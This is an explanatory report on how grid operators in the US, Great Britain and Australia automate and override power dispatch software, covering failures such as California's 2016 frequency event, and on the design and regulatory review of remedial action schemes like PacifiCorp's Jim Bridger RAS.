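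ERCOT's software typically takes about 20 seconds to run. It also runs early if the frequency falls below 59.91 Hz or rises above 60.09 Hz, or if a smaller deviation lasts more than a minute. Operators also differ in how far ahead they look. *Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market* (2026) explains that MISO solves for a single five-minute interval, while California solves for several and carries out only the first. Looking further ahead helps the software keep slow plants ready for a steep evening rise in demand.

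### Who approves the solution?

Five American grid operators give people noticeably different roles between the calculation and the instruction:

| Grid operator | Role of a person before base points go out | Year of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | Monitors the software, with no approval step | 2026 |
| California ISO | Can abort instructions before a countdown ends | 2016 |
| MISO | Receives the solution and may adjust it | 2022 |
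| PJM | Selects and approves one of several solutions | 2026 |
| ISO New England | Approves the base points | 2018 |

Texas comes closest to fully automatic dispatch. Under the procedure that ERCOT (2026) put into effect in July, the operator checks that SCED starts by itself every five minutes and that its solution is reasonable, and runs it by hand if it doesn't start. The base points are binding immediately, according to ESIG, an association of grid engineers and planners. SCED therefore has the same degree of authority as AGC.

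ERCOT may have intended dispatch to be automatic from the start. ERCOT's *SCED Base Point Dispatch* (2006), a design paper for the market that opened in 2010, recommended sending a base point after every SCED run and an updated target every four seconds, which companies could pass straight to most of their generators. It is unclear whether ERCOT's operators ever approved individual solutions.

In 2018, ERCOT was the only one of the six operators in Li and Hedman's comparison that did not schedule energy and reserves together in real time. It began doing so on 5 December 2025, according to *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026). Every five minutes, SCED now also selects which plants and batteries hold capacity back for emergencies.

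In a filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates these markets, PJM (2020) explained that its dispatchers still approved every solution by hand. It also described a possible long-term change in which the software would automatically approve a solution if nobody did so within five minutes.

Rebecca Carroll, PJM's director of dispatch, gave reasons for caution in a sworn statement. Before approving a solution, her dispatchers consider how well plants are following their instructions, how closely load is tracking the forecast, and whether any lines are near their limits. If a large generator fails, PJM has 15 minutes to recover and may need a new solution immediately. PJM also responds strongly to disturbances elsewhere on the grid, because its frequency bias is about 1,382 megawatts per 0.1 Hz.

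Most of these reasons support letting dispatchers run an extra solution at short notice, which automatic approval could still allow. Carroll also worried that more automation makes dispatchers less aware of what is happening on the grid. PJM normally trains its dispatchers on a simulator before it changes their software, and sometimes runs the new version in parallel with the old one. It had done neither for automatic approval, because nobody had yet written the software.

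PJM made the routine stricter but kept a person in it. PJM (2021) introduced a structured approval process for every five-minute interval, with exceptions for bad data, software faults and sudden grid events. A revision of its balancing manual drafted for December 2026 still has dispatchers "select the best solution" (PJM, 2026). They can't recheck thousands of contingencies in two minutes. In practice they mostly judge the load forecast, because that is the main difference between the solutions they choose from.

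It is less clear whether dispatch at MISO is automatic. *Just-In-Time Learning for Operational Risk Assessment in Power Grids* (2022) describes human operators receiving dispatch solutions, which they may adjust after checking them with the full alternating-current equations. That check would catch the kind of error that Li and Hedman found. But the description comes from researchers and does not make clear whether a solution takes effect if the operator does nothing. MISO's *Energy and Operating Reserve Markets Business Practices Manual* (2022) provides for rerunning SCED for the next interval after the sudden loss of a plant.

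The dispatch calculation was therefore automatic at all five operators, but it is clear only for Texas and California that the instructions went out unless someone intervened.

### Why power companies accept the result

Every five minutes, security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) sets how much each competing company may sell. Its objective is public, so a company that loses business can at least learn that the software was minimizing total cost, given the offers and operating limits.

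Minimising cost protects customers only if the offers are reasonable. In the example, only the city plant can supply the last 100 megawatts. If its owner asks for $400 instead of $40, the cheapest solution costs $43,000 an hour and is still optimal. ERCOT runs SCED twice in each cycle to reduce this kind of market power, according to its operator training (ERCOT, 2025). The first run sets reference prices using only the line limits that many companies compete to relieve. The second applies all the limits but caps the offers of plants that could exploit a local shortage.

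Engineers can also inspect the constraints one at a time. ERCOT's *SCED Inputs and Outputs* (2011) lists the inputs for each constraint, including the overloaded equipment, its limit, the flow before or after the contingency, and the shift factors. With this data, an engineer can check by hand why the software held back a particular plant.

The same list gives each constraint a maximum shadow price, which is the maximum cost allowed for relieving an overload by one megawatt. People set these caps in advance. If the cap in the example were $15, the software would leave the overload in place and let the remote plant supply all 250 megawatts, because relief costs $20 per megawatt. ERCOT's actual caps are far higher, but SCED can still leave a limit exceeded when relief would cost more than the cap.

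Prices give companies another way to check the software's decisions. If the price at a plant is well above its offer and the software still holds it at minimum output, its owner can ask why, though the reason may be that the plant can't change its output fast enough. In 2019, the independent monitor of PJM's market raised a broader question about how dispatchers ran and approved solutions and which of those solutions set prices. Dispatchers often approved more than one solution in five minutes, while the pricing program ran only once. In the first half of 2020, only 76 per cent of the approved solutions set a price. PJM slowed the automatic runs to one every five minutes that June, and the share rose to 90 per cent.

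MISO can recalculate its initial prices if it finds an error in the input data. This repays a company that lost money, but it comes too late to relieve an overloaded line.

### When the solver fails

The failure that worried Carroll happened in California on 9 November 2016. Traweek (2017), then head of system operations at the state's grid operator, described it in *November 9, 2016 Frequency Event*.

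From 11:15 that morning, inconsistent input data caused errors in the market software's 15-minute runs. The software fell back on the forward schedule from its last good run, but that schedule ended at 13:00. At 12:23 a faulty run treated the lack of a schedule after 13:00 as a decision to shut plants down. It produced hundreds of start-up and shutdown instructions. Operators tried to block the instructions, but many had already gone out, so they telephoned plants to cancel them.

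At 13:33 the software began to cut generation by 2,500 megawatts over 12 minutes. By 13:45 the area was 3,227 megawatts short, and the frequency had dropped to 59.83 Hz. The regional reliability coordinator ordered California to disconnect 1,000 megawatts of customers and withdrew the order seven minutes later, as an emergency run of the dispatch software brought generation back up.

Carroll told FERC that the dispatchers had been unable to override the software. According to Traweek, they had an abort button, but it worked properly only if they pressed it before a countdown ended. In one attempt, the button stopped the broadcast to the plants, but the instruction still passed to the market software, which then used wrong information about what the plants would do. An automatic block on suspicious solutions did not cover start-ups and shutdowns. The grid operator retrained its staff on the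 button. By March 2017 it was also working to extend the block to start-ups and shutdowns, and to make the software reuse the last good solution when its data were poor.

Under the fallback procedure that ERCOT (2026) adopted in September, the system automatically switches to emergency base points and stops sending SCED's results to the market if 425 seconds pass without a new SCED solution. The operator tries to run SCED by hand, warns the companies over a hotline, and raises or lowers the emergency base points if AGC is running out of room to hold the frequency.

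The timer can't detect a wrong solution that arrives on time. If bad input data produce erroneous results, ERCOT's operator has to notice and switch to emergency base points manually. The operator has to do the same if the program that calculates the plants' limits fails, because SCED may then appear to be available while its results are invalid.

If AGC fails too, ERCOT's operator picks a company with enough spare capacity and orders it to hold the frequency with its own plants. If that company runs short, the operator telephones others for help. Utilities ran their interconnections in much the same way in the 1930s, when one master station regulated frequency for the whole interconnection.

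## When and why do operators override automatic dispatch?

Dispatch software can have the authority to instruct power stations and still be corrected by people every day. In California, its instructions go out unless an operator stops them. Operators there raised the demand figure in the software's 15-minute runs by an average of about 1,400 megawatts between 6 and 7 p.m. in 2025, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) by the California ISO's internal market monitor. The monitor notes that all grid operators of this kind let their staff adjust the software's inputs and outputs because the models are so complex.

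The main interventions leave the software with different amounts of the work:

| Intervention | What the operator changes | What the software still does |
|---|---|---|
| Load adjustment | The demand that the software must meet | Selects the plants that meet it |
| Exceptional dispatch | One plant's start-up or output | Schedules the other plants around it |
| Blocked instruction | Whether a result goes out | Calculates the next result |
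| Direction | One plant's operation, by legal order | Schedules the other plants around it |

### Raising the demand figure

CAISO runs its real-time market in stages. An hour-ahead run schedules imports and exports, 15-minute runs start and stop the faster plants, and five-minute runs set the final outputs. Operators can add megawatts to the load forecast at each stage. They do this to make up for model errors, such as when plants deviate from their instructions, and to have spare capacity ready when solar output falls in the evening.

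Suppose the forecast for 7 p.m. is 30,000 megawatts. If operators add 1,400 in the earlier stages, the software schedules enough imports and power plants to supply 31,400. In the five-minute runs, operators added an average of about 430 for that hour, so the software then dispatches enough to meet about 30,430. The other 970 megawatts remain available in case the forecast was too low.

This margin raises prices because the software has to accept more expensive offers to meet the higher figure. The monitor found that the adjustments helped make 15-minute prices higher than five-minute prices in the evening. It also found that CAISO was an outlier in the western real-time market in how often, and by how much, its operators adjusted the 15-minute runs. The practice grew sharply in 2017. The largest additions of 2025, some above 2,500 megawatts, came during two days of unusually low solar output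 in March and a record heat wave in May.

In January 2026, CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) described load adjustment as "a ubiquitous practice" and reported early results from a pilot programme to reduce it. The pilot ran from late December to early March. CAISO reported in April 2026 that hour-ahead adjustments at peak hours had averaged 50 megawatts in January and February, compared with 1,400 in the same months of 2025. Operators used them about 1 per cent of the time. Exchanges with neighbouring areas scheduled in the 15-minute runs also matched the five-minute results more closely. A January storm pushed up gas prices, but CAISO described the season as relatively quiet, so the pilot did not test whether operators could do without the margin these adjustments provide when summer comes.

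*ISO's Responses to Stakeholder Comments for June's report* (CAISO, 2026) includes comments from The Energy Authority, a power trading company, which saw large upward adjustments return in July, again in the earlier stages and not in the five-minute runs. The company called them "persistent daily market interventions" and asked how they had affected imports, exports and trade with neighbouring areas. It also asked why the reserves CAISO had bought a day ahead were not enough. CAISO answered that its July performance report gave more context and that it would consider further analysis of causes and effects.

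In 2025, CAISO operators added to the day-ahead forecast on 48 per cent of days. On 1 May 2026 CAISO introduced imbalance reserves, which pay plants to be available in case real-time conditions differ from the day-ahead forecast. The reserves were an attempt to do part of the operators' job through the market. CAISO reported that in June operators adjusted the day-ahead forecast on only two days, by up to 810 megawatts. The reserves can't explain the whole decline, because these adjustments had already been minimal between October and January.

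Making the operators' margin a market product makes its price visible, but someone still has to decide how much to buy. Plants used little of the reserved capacity in June, and a group of California cities asked whether CAISO was buying the right amount.

### Orders outside the market

An operator who needs a particular plant can order it to run regardless of the software's solution. CAISO calls this exceptional dispatch. It supplied 0.41 per cent of the energy that customers in CAISO's area used in 2025, up from 0.34 per cent in 2024.

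Plants that operators had started or kept running at minimum output produced 59 per cent of that energy. A leading reason was to support local voltage, which a plant can do by producing or absorbing reactive power. The day-ahead market model does not directly include every voltage requirement, so if a plant is needed but the model does not schedule it on economic grounds, an operator has to order it on. Operators also issued orders to secure plants that could raise their output quickly or to manage limits on the lines.

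Operators instruct new plants by hand during testing because these plants do not submit offers, so some exceptional dispatches have little to do with software errors. Testing was the main reason for orders to plants whose costs were above the market price. In the last quarter of 2025, one wind project, SunZia, accounted for more than 60 per cent of the exceptional energy that would probably have cleared the market anyway.

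The direct cost is small. Plants under these orders can claim extra payments when market prices do not cover their costs. These payments came to about $8.4 million in 2025, or about 0.1 per cent of the $8.45 billion total cost of wholesale electricity in CAISO's area. The larger complaint is that exceptional dispatches do not set the market price, so the price does not reflect the cost of keeping the voltage up. An owner who knows that operators need its plant may also ask for too much, so CAISO limits what plants can earn from some kinds of order.

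Operators can defend overrides on the grounds that the software's prices are sometimes wrong. CAISO's operators began blocking five-minute results in 2011, when staff and market participants were worried about issuing prices and instructions they knew were faulty. Blocking a bad result often meant that CAISO did not have to correct the price later.

The monitor attributes blocked instructions to incorrect measurements, faults in the flow of data between programs, and plants that the software models badly, such as pumped-storage plants, which move water uphill to store energy. CAISO also reported that bad telemetry from one storage plant distorted the real-time demand forecast for an entire balancing area.

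Operators can block instructions to start a plant, stop it or change its configuration. In 2025, 63 per cent of the instructions they blocked were to shut down. Like the upward load adjustments, blocking a shutdown keeps more supply available. This caution is understandable because too little supply can leave customers without power, while running an unneeded plant costs money.

### Skipped batteries in Great Britain

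Dispatch is less automatic in Great Britain, where control room engineers choose among offers with advice from software. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) pays plants and batteries to change their output through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. NESO took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about 280 an hour.

If a battery offers power at £80 a megawatt-hour and an engineer instead accepts a gas plant's offer at £100, the engineer has "skipped" the battery. For 50 megawatts over one hour, the choice costs an extra £1,000. NESO publishes a skip rate for all its balancing actions and a narrower one that it uses for its target. The method excludes units that NESO could not have used because they were behind a network constraint.

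Battery owners made the skip rate a public issue in 2023, when their trade body complained to the grid operator that the rate for large batteries had averaged 80 per cent over the previous winter and spring, as Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) reported. NESO has since changed how it calculates the rate, so that figure is not comparable with recent ones. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, says the rate across all technologies fell under the new method from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent in December. He also credits better data and changes in procedure. The rate averaged 39 per cent for the year, and NESO set a target of 30 per cent for the first half of 2026.

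Part of the improvement came from the Open Balancing Platform, new software that went live in December 2023 with an algorithm for dispatching many units at once. This matters because one large gas plant can replace dozens of small batteries and takes a single instruction. Battery dispatch has since grown more than tenfold by volume. But NESO told the industry that its plans for 2025 also included more dispatch engineers, so the software does not explain the whole change.

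NESO's engineers also lacked good enough data on how much energy each battery held. If a battery runs out halfway through an instruction, the engineer has to find a replacement. A change to the grid rules, GC0166, gives the control room better data.

NESO tested 25 possible causes of skips and finished evaluating the most important ones in April 2026. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* classes an effect as strong if it changes the skip rate by more than 2 per cent, and as weak if the change is below 0.5 per cent:

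| Strength of effect | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Strong | Units held back for frequency response; reserve contracts; accepting a costlier offer in another zone |
| Moderate | Features of the dispatch software; failed data links; wind forecast errors; keeping spare capacity before the peak |
| Weak | Individual engineers' decisions; short-term demand forecasts; difficult system conditions |

The result suggests that the skip rate is a poor measure of human overrides. Individual judgement had only a weak effect on it, although NESO warns that this part of the analysis has clear limitations. The software had a moderate effect. Some skips were not bad choices, because a unit that NESO pays to respond to frequency has to keep some capacity free. The older method could count that capacity as skipped, which NESO has since corrected.

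Battery owners still have grounds for complaint. According to Modo Energy, a battery market research company, batteries offered NESO more than twice as much volume in the summer of 2026 as a year earlier, but NESO accepted almost the same amount. The share it accepted therefore fell by about half, despite the new platform. The skip rate may not have risen, because some of the extra offers may have been too expensive or in the wrong place. NESO says that some skips are unavoidable on a secure grid and that it has already made most of the easier improvements.

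### Directions in Australia

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) can direct a plant to run when the market's schedule would leave the grid insecure. It has used this power most in South Australia, which has a lot of wind and solar power and few connections to the rest of the country. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, counts 287 security directions there in the year to June 2025, down from 427 the year before (*The National Electricity Market Reliability & Security Report FY2025*, 2026). The other states had eight between them.

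On a windy or sunny day, cheap renewable power can supply nearly all of South Australia's demand, so owners of gas plants have little reason to run them. But the grid also needed large rotating generators to stay stable. AEMO required at least two, so that one would remain if the other failed, and directed gas plants to stay on when the market would have left fewer than two running.

Directions fell more because of new equipment and rule changes than because of better dispatch software. South Australia installed four synchronous condensers, rotating machines that help stabilise the grid without burning fuel. The first stage of a new interstate line also opened. In 2025 AEMO reduced the minimum number of large generators required to one under some conditions, and on 10 September renewables reached 98.7 per cent of the state's generation.

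The commission expects directions to fall again, partly because AEMO can now call on security services instead of issuing them. The number of directions will then fall even if AEMO still has to call on the same plants.

AEMO has started directing batteries. Rooftop solar can push demand on the main grid so low that too little is left for the generators that keep it stable. In November 2025 the Torrens Island battery became the first to receive a direction for this reason, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* (2025). The article cites Modo Energy's finding that the directions stopped the battery from charging when prices were best. AEMO presumably wanted the battery to have room to charge during the hours when demand would be lowest.

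AEMO directed another battery in December and directed Torrens Island for seven hours the following March. It cited an "elevated risk of insufficient demand to maintain a secure operating state." Directed plants can claim compensation, and an independent expert decides claims that AEMO considers unreasonable.

The commission's reliability panel has also proposed that prices drop automatically to the market's floor in the most severe low-demand conditions. This would give battery operators and large customers a strong reason to use more power without waiting for an order.

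### Do overrides fall as software improves?

Better software can reduce the number of overrides, but new equipment and new software also give operators reasons to intervene. Until CAISO changed its real-time software in November 2025, staff might have had to exclude a plant whose limits made the whole problem impossible to solve. The software now relaxes the limit just enough to find a solution, which reduced failed runs and manual work, but the plant may occasionally be unable to follow the resulting instruction.

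On 4 February 2026, a software patch caused nine of that month's 20 market disruptions. In July, an overloaded database stopped some of the 15-minute runs from finishing on time, according to CAISO's *Market Update Meeting Minutes* (2026). Operators blocked about a third more five-minute results in 2025 than in 2024.

One type of override can rise while another falls. While the pilot was reducing load adjustments, exceptional dispatch totaled 156,062 megawatt-hours in January 2026 and 136,833 in February, according to CAISO. That is an average of just over 200 megawatts, about twice the 2025 level if CAISO's staff and the market monitor count exceptional dispatch the same way. Operators may have used it to replace the margin that load adjustments had provided, but tests of new plants could also explain much of the increase.

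Dispatch software keeps its authority despite these corrections because most of them are narrow. When an operator adds 1,400 megawatts to the forecast, the software still chooses which plants will supply them, and when an operator orders a gas plant on for voltage, the software rearranges the others. In each case the operator has specific information that is missing from the model and can enter it as a number. Still, operators rather than the optimisation largely decided how much spare capacity California carried into the evening in 2025.

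Operators can correct only the errors they notice, so a low number of overrides would not prove that the software was right. From March 2021 to September 2025, CAISO's five-minute market software wrongly classed some line limits as uncompetitive, even though operators review its results every five minutes. The error may have led the software to cap plants' offers unnecessarily, though CAISO thinks the effect was limited.

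## What made remedial action schemes acceptable as automatic controls?

A dispatcher who notices a bad five-minute solution often has time to block it. A remedial action scheme (RAS) may disconnect part of a large power station within a tenth of a second of a fault, which is too fast for anyone to intervene, so its owners have to find its mistakes in advance or learn of them afterwards. Grid companies have still installed these schemes widely. The regional counts in NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) add up to 462 for North America in 2011. Of those, 192 were in the western interconnection, where long lines carry power from remote stations to cities.

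*PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) describes in unusual detail the design of one western scheme, the version that entered service that year at the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming. Miller worked for PacifiCorp, which operates the plant, and his co-authors worked for the supplier, Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories.

### Five cycles to disconnect a generator

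Jim Bridger burns coal from a neighbouring mine in four 530-megawatt units. Most of its power travels west over three 345-kilovolt lines to customers in Idaho, Oregon and Washington. The plant has relied on a RAS since its owners built it in the early 1970s.

The danger is a short circuit on one of those lines. Voltage drops to zero at the fault and falls so far at the generators that they can deliver little power. Steam keeps pushing the turbines, so the rotors speed up. Relays then disconnect the faulted line and power flows again, but through two lines instead of three. By then the rotors have moved ahead of the rest of the grid, and they swing back and forth against it. The swings die down if the plant was sending out little power, but if it was sending out a lot, they may continue until the generators fall out of step with the grid.

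Disconnecting one or two generating units reduces the power the remaining lines must carry, which lets the other units settle. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability in the western interconnection, requires that voltage fall no more than 30 per cent on the first swing. To meet that limit after the worst faults, the scheme must disconnect a generator within five cycles (83 milliseconds) of the fault's start.

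The line relays need 16 milliseconds to detect a severe fault close to the plant, and the generator's circuit breaker needs 25 milliseconds to open. The remedial action scheme (RAS) has 20 milliseconds in between, and in tests it took less than 17. The whole sequence takes at most 61 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time a person needs just to react.

The scheme sometimes waits briefly before tripping a unit so that it can identify the fault and disconnect no more than necessary. A fault between one phase and the ground is less severe, but it can spread to other phases while the relays are still clearing it. If the scheme had already tripped a unit that was too small for the worse fault, it would have to trip another.

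### What the owners gained

No operator could act in time after a line failed, so without the scheme the plant would have had to run at reduced output all the time. Jim Bridger, which has a capacity of more than 2,200 megawatts, must limit its output to 1,300 megawatts when the entire RAS is out of service. The scheme therefore allows at least 900 megawatts of additional output whenever the plant could otherwise run at full capacity. At an assumed price of $30 a megawatt-hour, that is about $650,000 of sales a day, before fuel costs.

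*Idaho Power RAS* (Vaughn, Schloss and colleagues, 2010) gives similar reasons for a neighbouring scheme. The scheme cost a fraction as much as a new line or power station and let Idaho Power postpone that spending. Its predecessor had only two possible actions, and staff had to adjust it or switch it off by hand whenever a related line was out for repair. Flows then had to drop drastically, and the company lost revenue.

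The same paper repeats a claim that a fast RAS can double the power an existing grid can transfer. The supplier's engineers helped write the paper, so the figure deserves some caution. The increase at Jim Bridger, from 1,300 to 2,200 megawatts, is about 70 per cent.

Some of these schemes handle problems that develop slowly enough that an operator might manage them by hand. Most of Idaho Power's limits in the area are thermal, meaning that after one line fails, another takes minutes to overheat. Idaho Power automated the response anyway. When NERC's engineers reviewed the definition of a RAS, they considered a general exemption for schemes that only do what an operator could do in reasonable time. They decided against it because they believed any automatic system that can affect the grid's reliability needs study, even if its owner installed it for convenience.

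Operating staff had early doubts about the growing use of these schemes. *An operations view of special protection systems* (Nielsen and Taylor, 1988) presented four short reports from people who ran grids with many of them. One reported that their rapid spread made operations more difficult, and another covered documentation problems. To predict what will happen if a line fails, an operator also has to know what every nearby scheme will do and whether two of them will respond to the same event.

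### Deciding before the fault

Twenty milliseconds is too short to collect measurements from hundreds of kilometres away and work out how many generators to trip, so the Jim Bridger scheme does this work before a fault occurs. Every 200 milliseconds it reads the plant's output, the line flows and which equipment is out of service, and uses them to calculate up to 64 arming levels. An arming level is the amount of power above which a particular fault would require the scheme to act.

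For each possible fault, the scheme then calculates how much generation it would have to disconnect:

G = K × (F − A) − X

G is the amount in megawatts. F is either the plant's output or its flow on the lines, A is the arming level for that fault, and K is a coefficient that usually equals 1. X is the amount the scheme has disconnected in the past five seconds. If G is zero or less, the scheme does nothing.

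Suppose the plant is sending out 2,000 megawatts, and the arming level for a severe fault on one line is 1,600. G is then 400 megawatts, so tripping one unit is enough. For a milder fault on the same line, the arming level might be 2,100, so the scheme would leave all four units running.

The scheme stores a table that lists which units to trip for each fault, so when a fault occurs it only has to look up the right entry. Operators have first choice of which units the scheme will trip. They can't approve the action when a fault occurs, but they can see the table on a screen at any time beforehand.

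The X in the formula matters when two faults come close together. The first disturbance makes the measurements swing, so the scheme freezes its calculations for five seconds. Suppose a second line fails during that time, and the arming level for losing both lines is 1,200 megawatts. The frozen readings still show 2,000 megawatts, 800 above that level, so the scheme would otherwise trip two more units. But it has already tripped one unit that was producing 500 megawatts. Subtracting that leaves 300, so it trips only one more. It can trip at most two units in each pass through its logic.

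This rule is much longer than the rules for governors and relays. The arming equation uses eight gain factors, which depend on the type of fault, the combination of equipment out of service and the season. One set of values alone has 256,000 entries (64 × 1,000 × 4). Nobody can check such a table by reading it. But the values come from engineers' studies of the grid under defined conditions, and the same inputs always select the same values. An engineer who doubts an entry can look it up and repeat the study behind it.

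The 2009 scheme was complex so that it could avoid unnecessary trips. It was the plant's third, and each one monitored more of the grid than the last. A scheme has to be set for the worst case of any condition it doesn't monitor, so the older ones tripped units that could safely have stayed on. The lines cross 240 miles of high, rugged country and have about 0.8 faults a week, most of which require no trip. Each trip of a large coal unit is expensive and makes the unit less reliable.

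PacifiCorp later extended the scheme to wind farms. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*, explain that new wind power from eastern Wyoming now shares the western lines, whose combined limit stays at 2,400 megawatts. The revised program treats the power arriving from the east as a fifth unit and can trip three of the farms. Tripping a megawatt of wind helps less than tripping a megawatt of coal because the farms are further away, so operators enter an effectiveness factor. With a factor of 1.25, a 500-megawatt farm would count as 400 megawatts.

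PacifiCorp and the supplier simulated the loss of two of the three western lines. Without the RAS, voltages violated WECC's limits regardless of the coal plant's output. With the RAS, the grid stayed stable as long as the coal units tripped within five cycles and the wind farms within eight.

### Two out of three

The scheme can fail to trip a unit when it should, or trip one when it shouldn't. Engineers call avoiding the first error dependability and avoiding the second security. Simple backup improves dependability but reduces security. If any of three controllers can trip a unit, a missed trip is very unlikely, but each extra controller is another possible source of false trips.

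Jim Bridger's answer was voting. Three controllers each receive the measurements, do the calculations and compare results, and at least two must agree before a unit trips. If each one fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that two or more fail together is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 1 per cent, this is 0.000297 + 0.000001, or about 0.03 per cent. The table assumes that each controller has a 1 per cent chance of making either kind of error when that error is possible.

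| Arrangement | Fails to act when it should | Acts when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three can act | 0.0001% | 3% |
| All three must agree | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two separate voting systems, either of which can act | 0.00001% | 0.06% |

Jim Bridger uses the arrangement in the last row of the table. Its two systems, named C and D, have three controllers each and use separate communication networks and batteries. The second system nearly eliminates missed trips in theory, but it roughly doubles the small chance of a false one. Having two systems also lets engineers take one out of service for testing while the other protects the grid.

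Having two systems created a risk that the plant would lose two units instead of one. If a unit's output is close to a threshold, C may choose to trip one unit while D chooses another. In tests, C and D reached different decisions "quite often", mainly because their measuring instruments differed slightly. A separate supervisory unit, with its own backup, therefore compares the two tables before any fault occurs. If they disagree, only the system with fewer equipment alarms is allowed to act. If both are equally healthy, the supervisor uses a choice the engineers made in advance. The comparison takes about 12 milliseconds. After a fault that trips a unit, the scheme holds any further event for 16 milliseconds so that the supervisor can catch up.

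### When all the copies are wrong

The figure of 0.03 per cent holds only if the controllers fail independently. If one in ten of their failures affects all three at once, the shared failures alone contribute 0.1 per cent, and the total rises to about 0.12 per cent, four times the original figure. With two voting systems, a shared fault that reaches both raises the chance of a missed trip from about one in 11 million to one in 1,000, and adding a third system would barely reduce it.

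*Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2010) gives a fuller calculation for the relays that protect a single line. With three fully separate sets of equipment and two-out-of-three voting, it estimates that the protection would be unable to clear a fault quickly for about 84 minutes a year. Almost all of that time comes from circuit breakers that fail to interrupt the current, which voting cannot fix. Including shared failures multiplies the estimate by 7.3, to about ten hours a year.

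They identify errors in settings and design as the most common shared fault, well ahead of simultaneous hardware failures. If an engineer enters the wrong arming level, all three controllers use it and vote the same way, as identical copies of a learned model would. In the calculation, careful review of settings and designs and more thorough testing cut the ten hours to a little over two.

These estimates are rough because the engineers, who worked for a relay manufacturer, assumed without measuring that shared settings and design errors cause half as much downtime as individual settings errors. A different assumption would change the factor of 7.3 a good deal, but not the reason voting stops helping, which is that identical controllers repeat the same mistake.

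PacifiCorp's main protection against shared mistakes was testing. A simulator can feed artificial measurements to system C or D while the other remains in service. Engineers ran several hundred scenarios in a few hours and watched how the scheme responded to each. They could also replay recordings of real disturbances to see what new settings would have done. PacifiCorp's engineers and the supplier's spent at least two months in one place finishing the software, partly so that the plant's own staff would understand the logic well enough to analyse events later. They then connected the new scheme alongside the old one and checked every input and output. These checks can reveal a wrong entry in the table if someone thinks to test the condition it covers.

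### What an outside reviewer has to approve

The owner of a remedial action scheme profits from it, but a mistake may black out someone else's customers. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012-2) therefore requires an outside review. Federal regulators approved the standard in 2017.

Before a new scheme goes into service, its owner sends the reliability coordinator a description of the events it responds to, its actions and logic, the studies behind it and the plan for testing it. The coordinator has four months to review this, unless they agree on a different schedule, and the owner must resolve every problem the coordinator finds. NERC chose the reliability coordinator as reviewer because the coordinator sees the widest area and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme.

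The review asks what would happen if a single component failed, and it covers both kinds of error:

- If a component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standards require for that event.
- If a component malfunctions and sets off the scheme for no reason, the grid must remain stable, without cascading outages, overloaded equipment or unacceptable voltages.

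An owner can meet the first requirement without duplicating everything. NERC describes one method, which is to arm more generation than necessary. If the grid needs to lose 400 megawatts, the scheme could be ready to trip two 400-megawatt units, so that it still removes enough generation if one breaker sticks. The drawback is that the grid loses 800 megawatts when both breakers work.

The second requirement limits what an owner can hand over to the scheme. The grid has to be able to withstand a component malfunction, however rare. This is stricter than requiring a low failure rate, and much easier to check, because engineers can simulate the unwanted trip and see whether the grid survives. But it covers only one faulty component at a time. The grid still depends on reviewers and testers to catch a wrong setting that would make every controller trip the wrong units.

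The coordinator may class a RAS as "limited impact" if neither its failure nor its false operation could cause or contribute to cascading, instability, voltage collapse or similar trouble on the main grid. The owner then doesn't have to meet the two single-component requirements. An example is a scheme that trips generation to relieve one overloaded line, where studies show that the damage would stay local. NERC also accepted as a starting point an existing western category, which covered schemes whose failure would cause the loss of less than 300 megawatts of load and less than 1,000 megawatts of generation, among other conditions. Jim Bridger would be very unlikely to qualify, since all four of its units could fall out of step.

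Approval is not permanent. The standard sets a timetable for checking schemes that are already in service:

| Check | Who is responsible | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scheme still solve the problem, without interfering with other controls? | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Did it act correctly in a real event? | Owner | Within 120 days of an operation, or of a failure to operate |
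| How will the owner correct a deficiency? | Owner | Plan due within six months |
| Does the equipment work in a functional test? | Owner | At least every six years, or every twelve for limited impact |

The five-year evaluation matters because changes to the grid, such as a new line or power station, can make a once-correct action useless or harmful even when every component still works as designed. After an event, the owner has to establish whether the right breaker opened, whether conditions called for the scheme, whether its action solved the problem, and whether it had any adverse effects.

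Under an older WECC rule, if a scheme acted falsely and at least two equivalent schemes remained in service, its owner had to switch it off within 22 hours of identifying the error.

Under PRC-012-2, an owner needs a new approval to change a scheme's logic, actions or the conditions it monitors, but not to change only the threshold at which it arms, for example from 500 to 450 megawatts. This exemption is practical because thresholds change often, and a four-month review of each change would leave schemes running on outdated settings. But it also allows some of the numbers most likely to be wrong to change without outside review until the next evaluation.

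### How often protection goes wrong

*Industry experience with special protection schemes* (Anderson and LeReverend, 1996) reported a joint survey by the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and CIGRE, an international association for large electric systems. The two bodies asked the people who designed and operated the schemes how reliably the schemes had performed, what reliability criteria the designers had used, and how they had checked that a design met them. By then, the Jim Bridger power plant had depended on a RAS for more than 20 years. Its owners had given the scheme authority based on their own studies, before the survey pooled other companies' experience.

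Recent statistics mostly combine all protection systems, including the ordinary relays on lines and transformers, so the rate of misoperation for remedial action schemes alone could be higher or lower. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) calculates the rate by dividing the number of misoperations by the number of times that protection operated. In the western interconnection, the rate was 4.55 per cent in 2024, the lowest in five years. It was 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q3 2025*, and 4.3 per cent in the fourth quarter, when WECC counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6 per cent for the neighbouring Midwest region in 2024.

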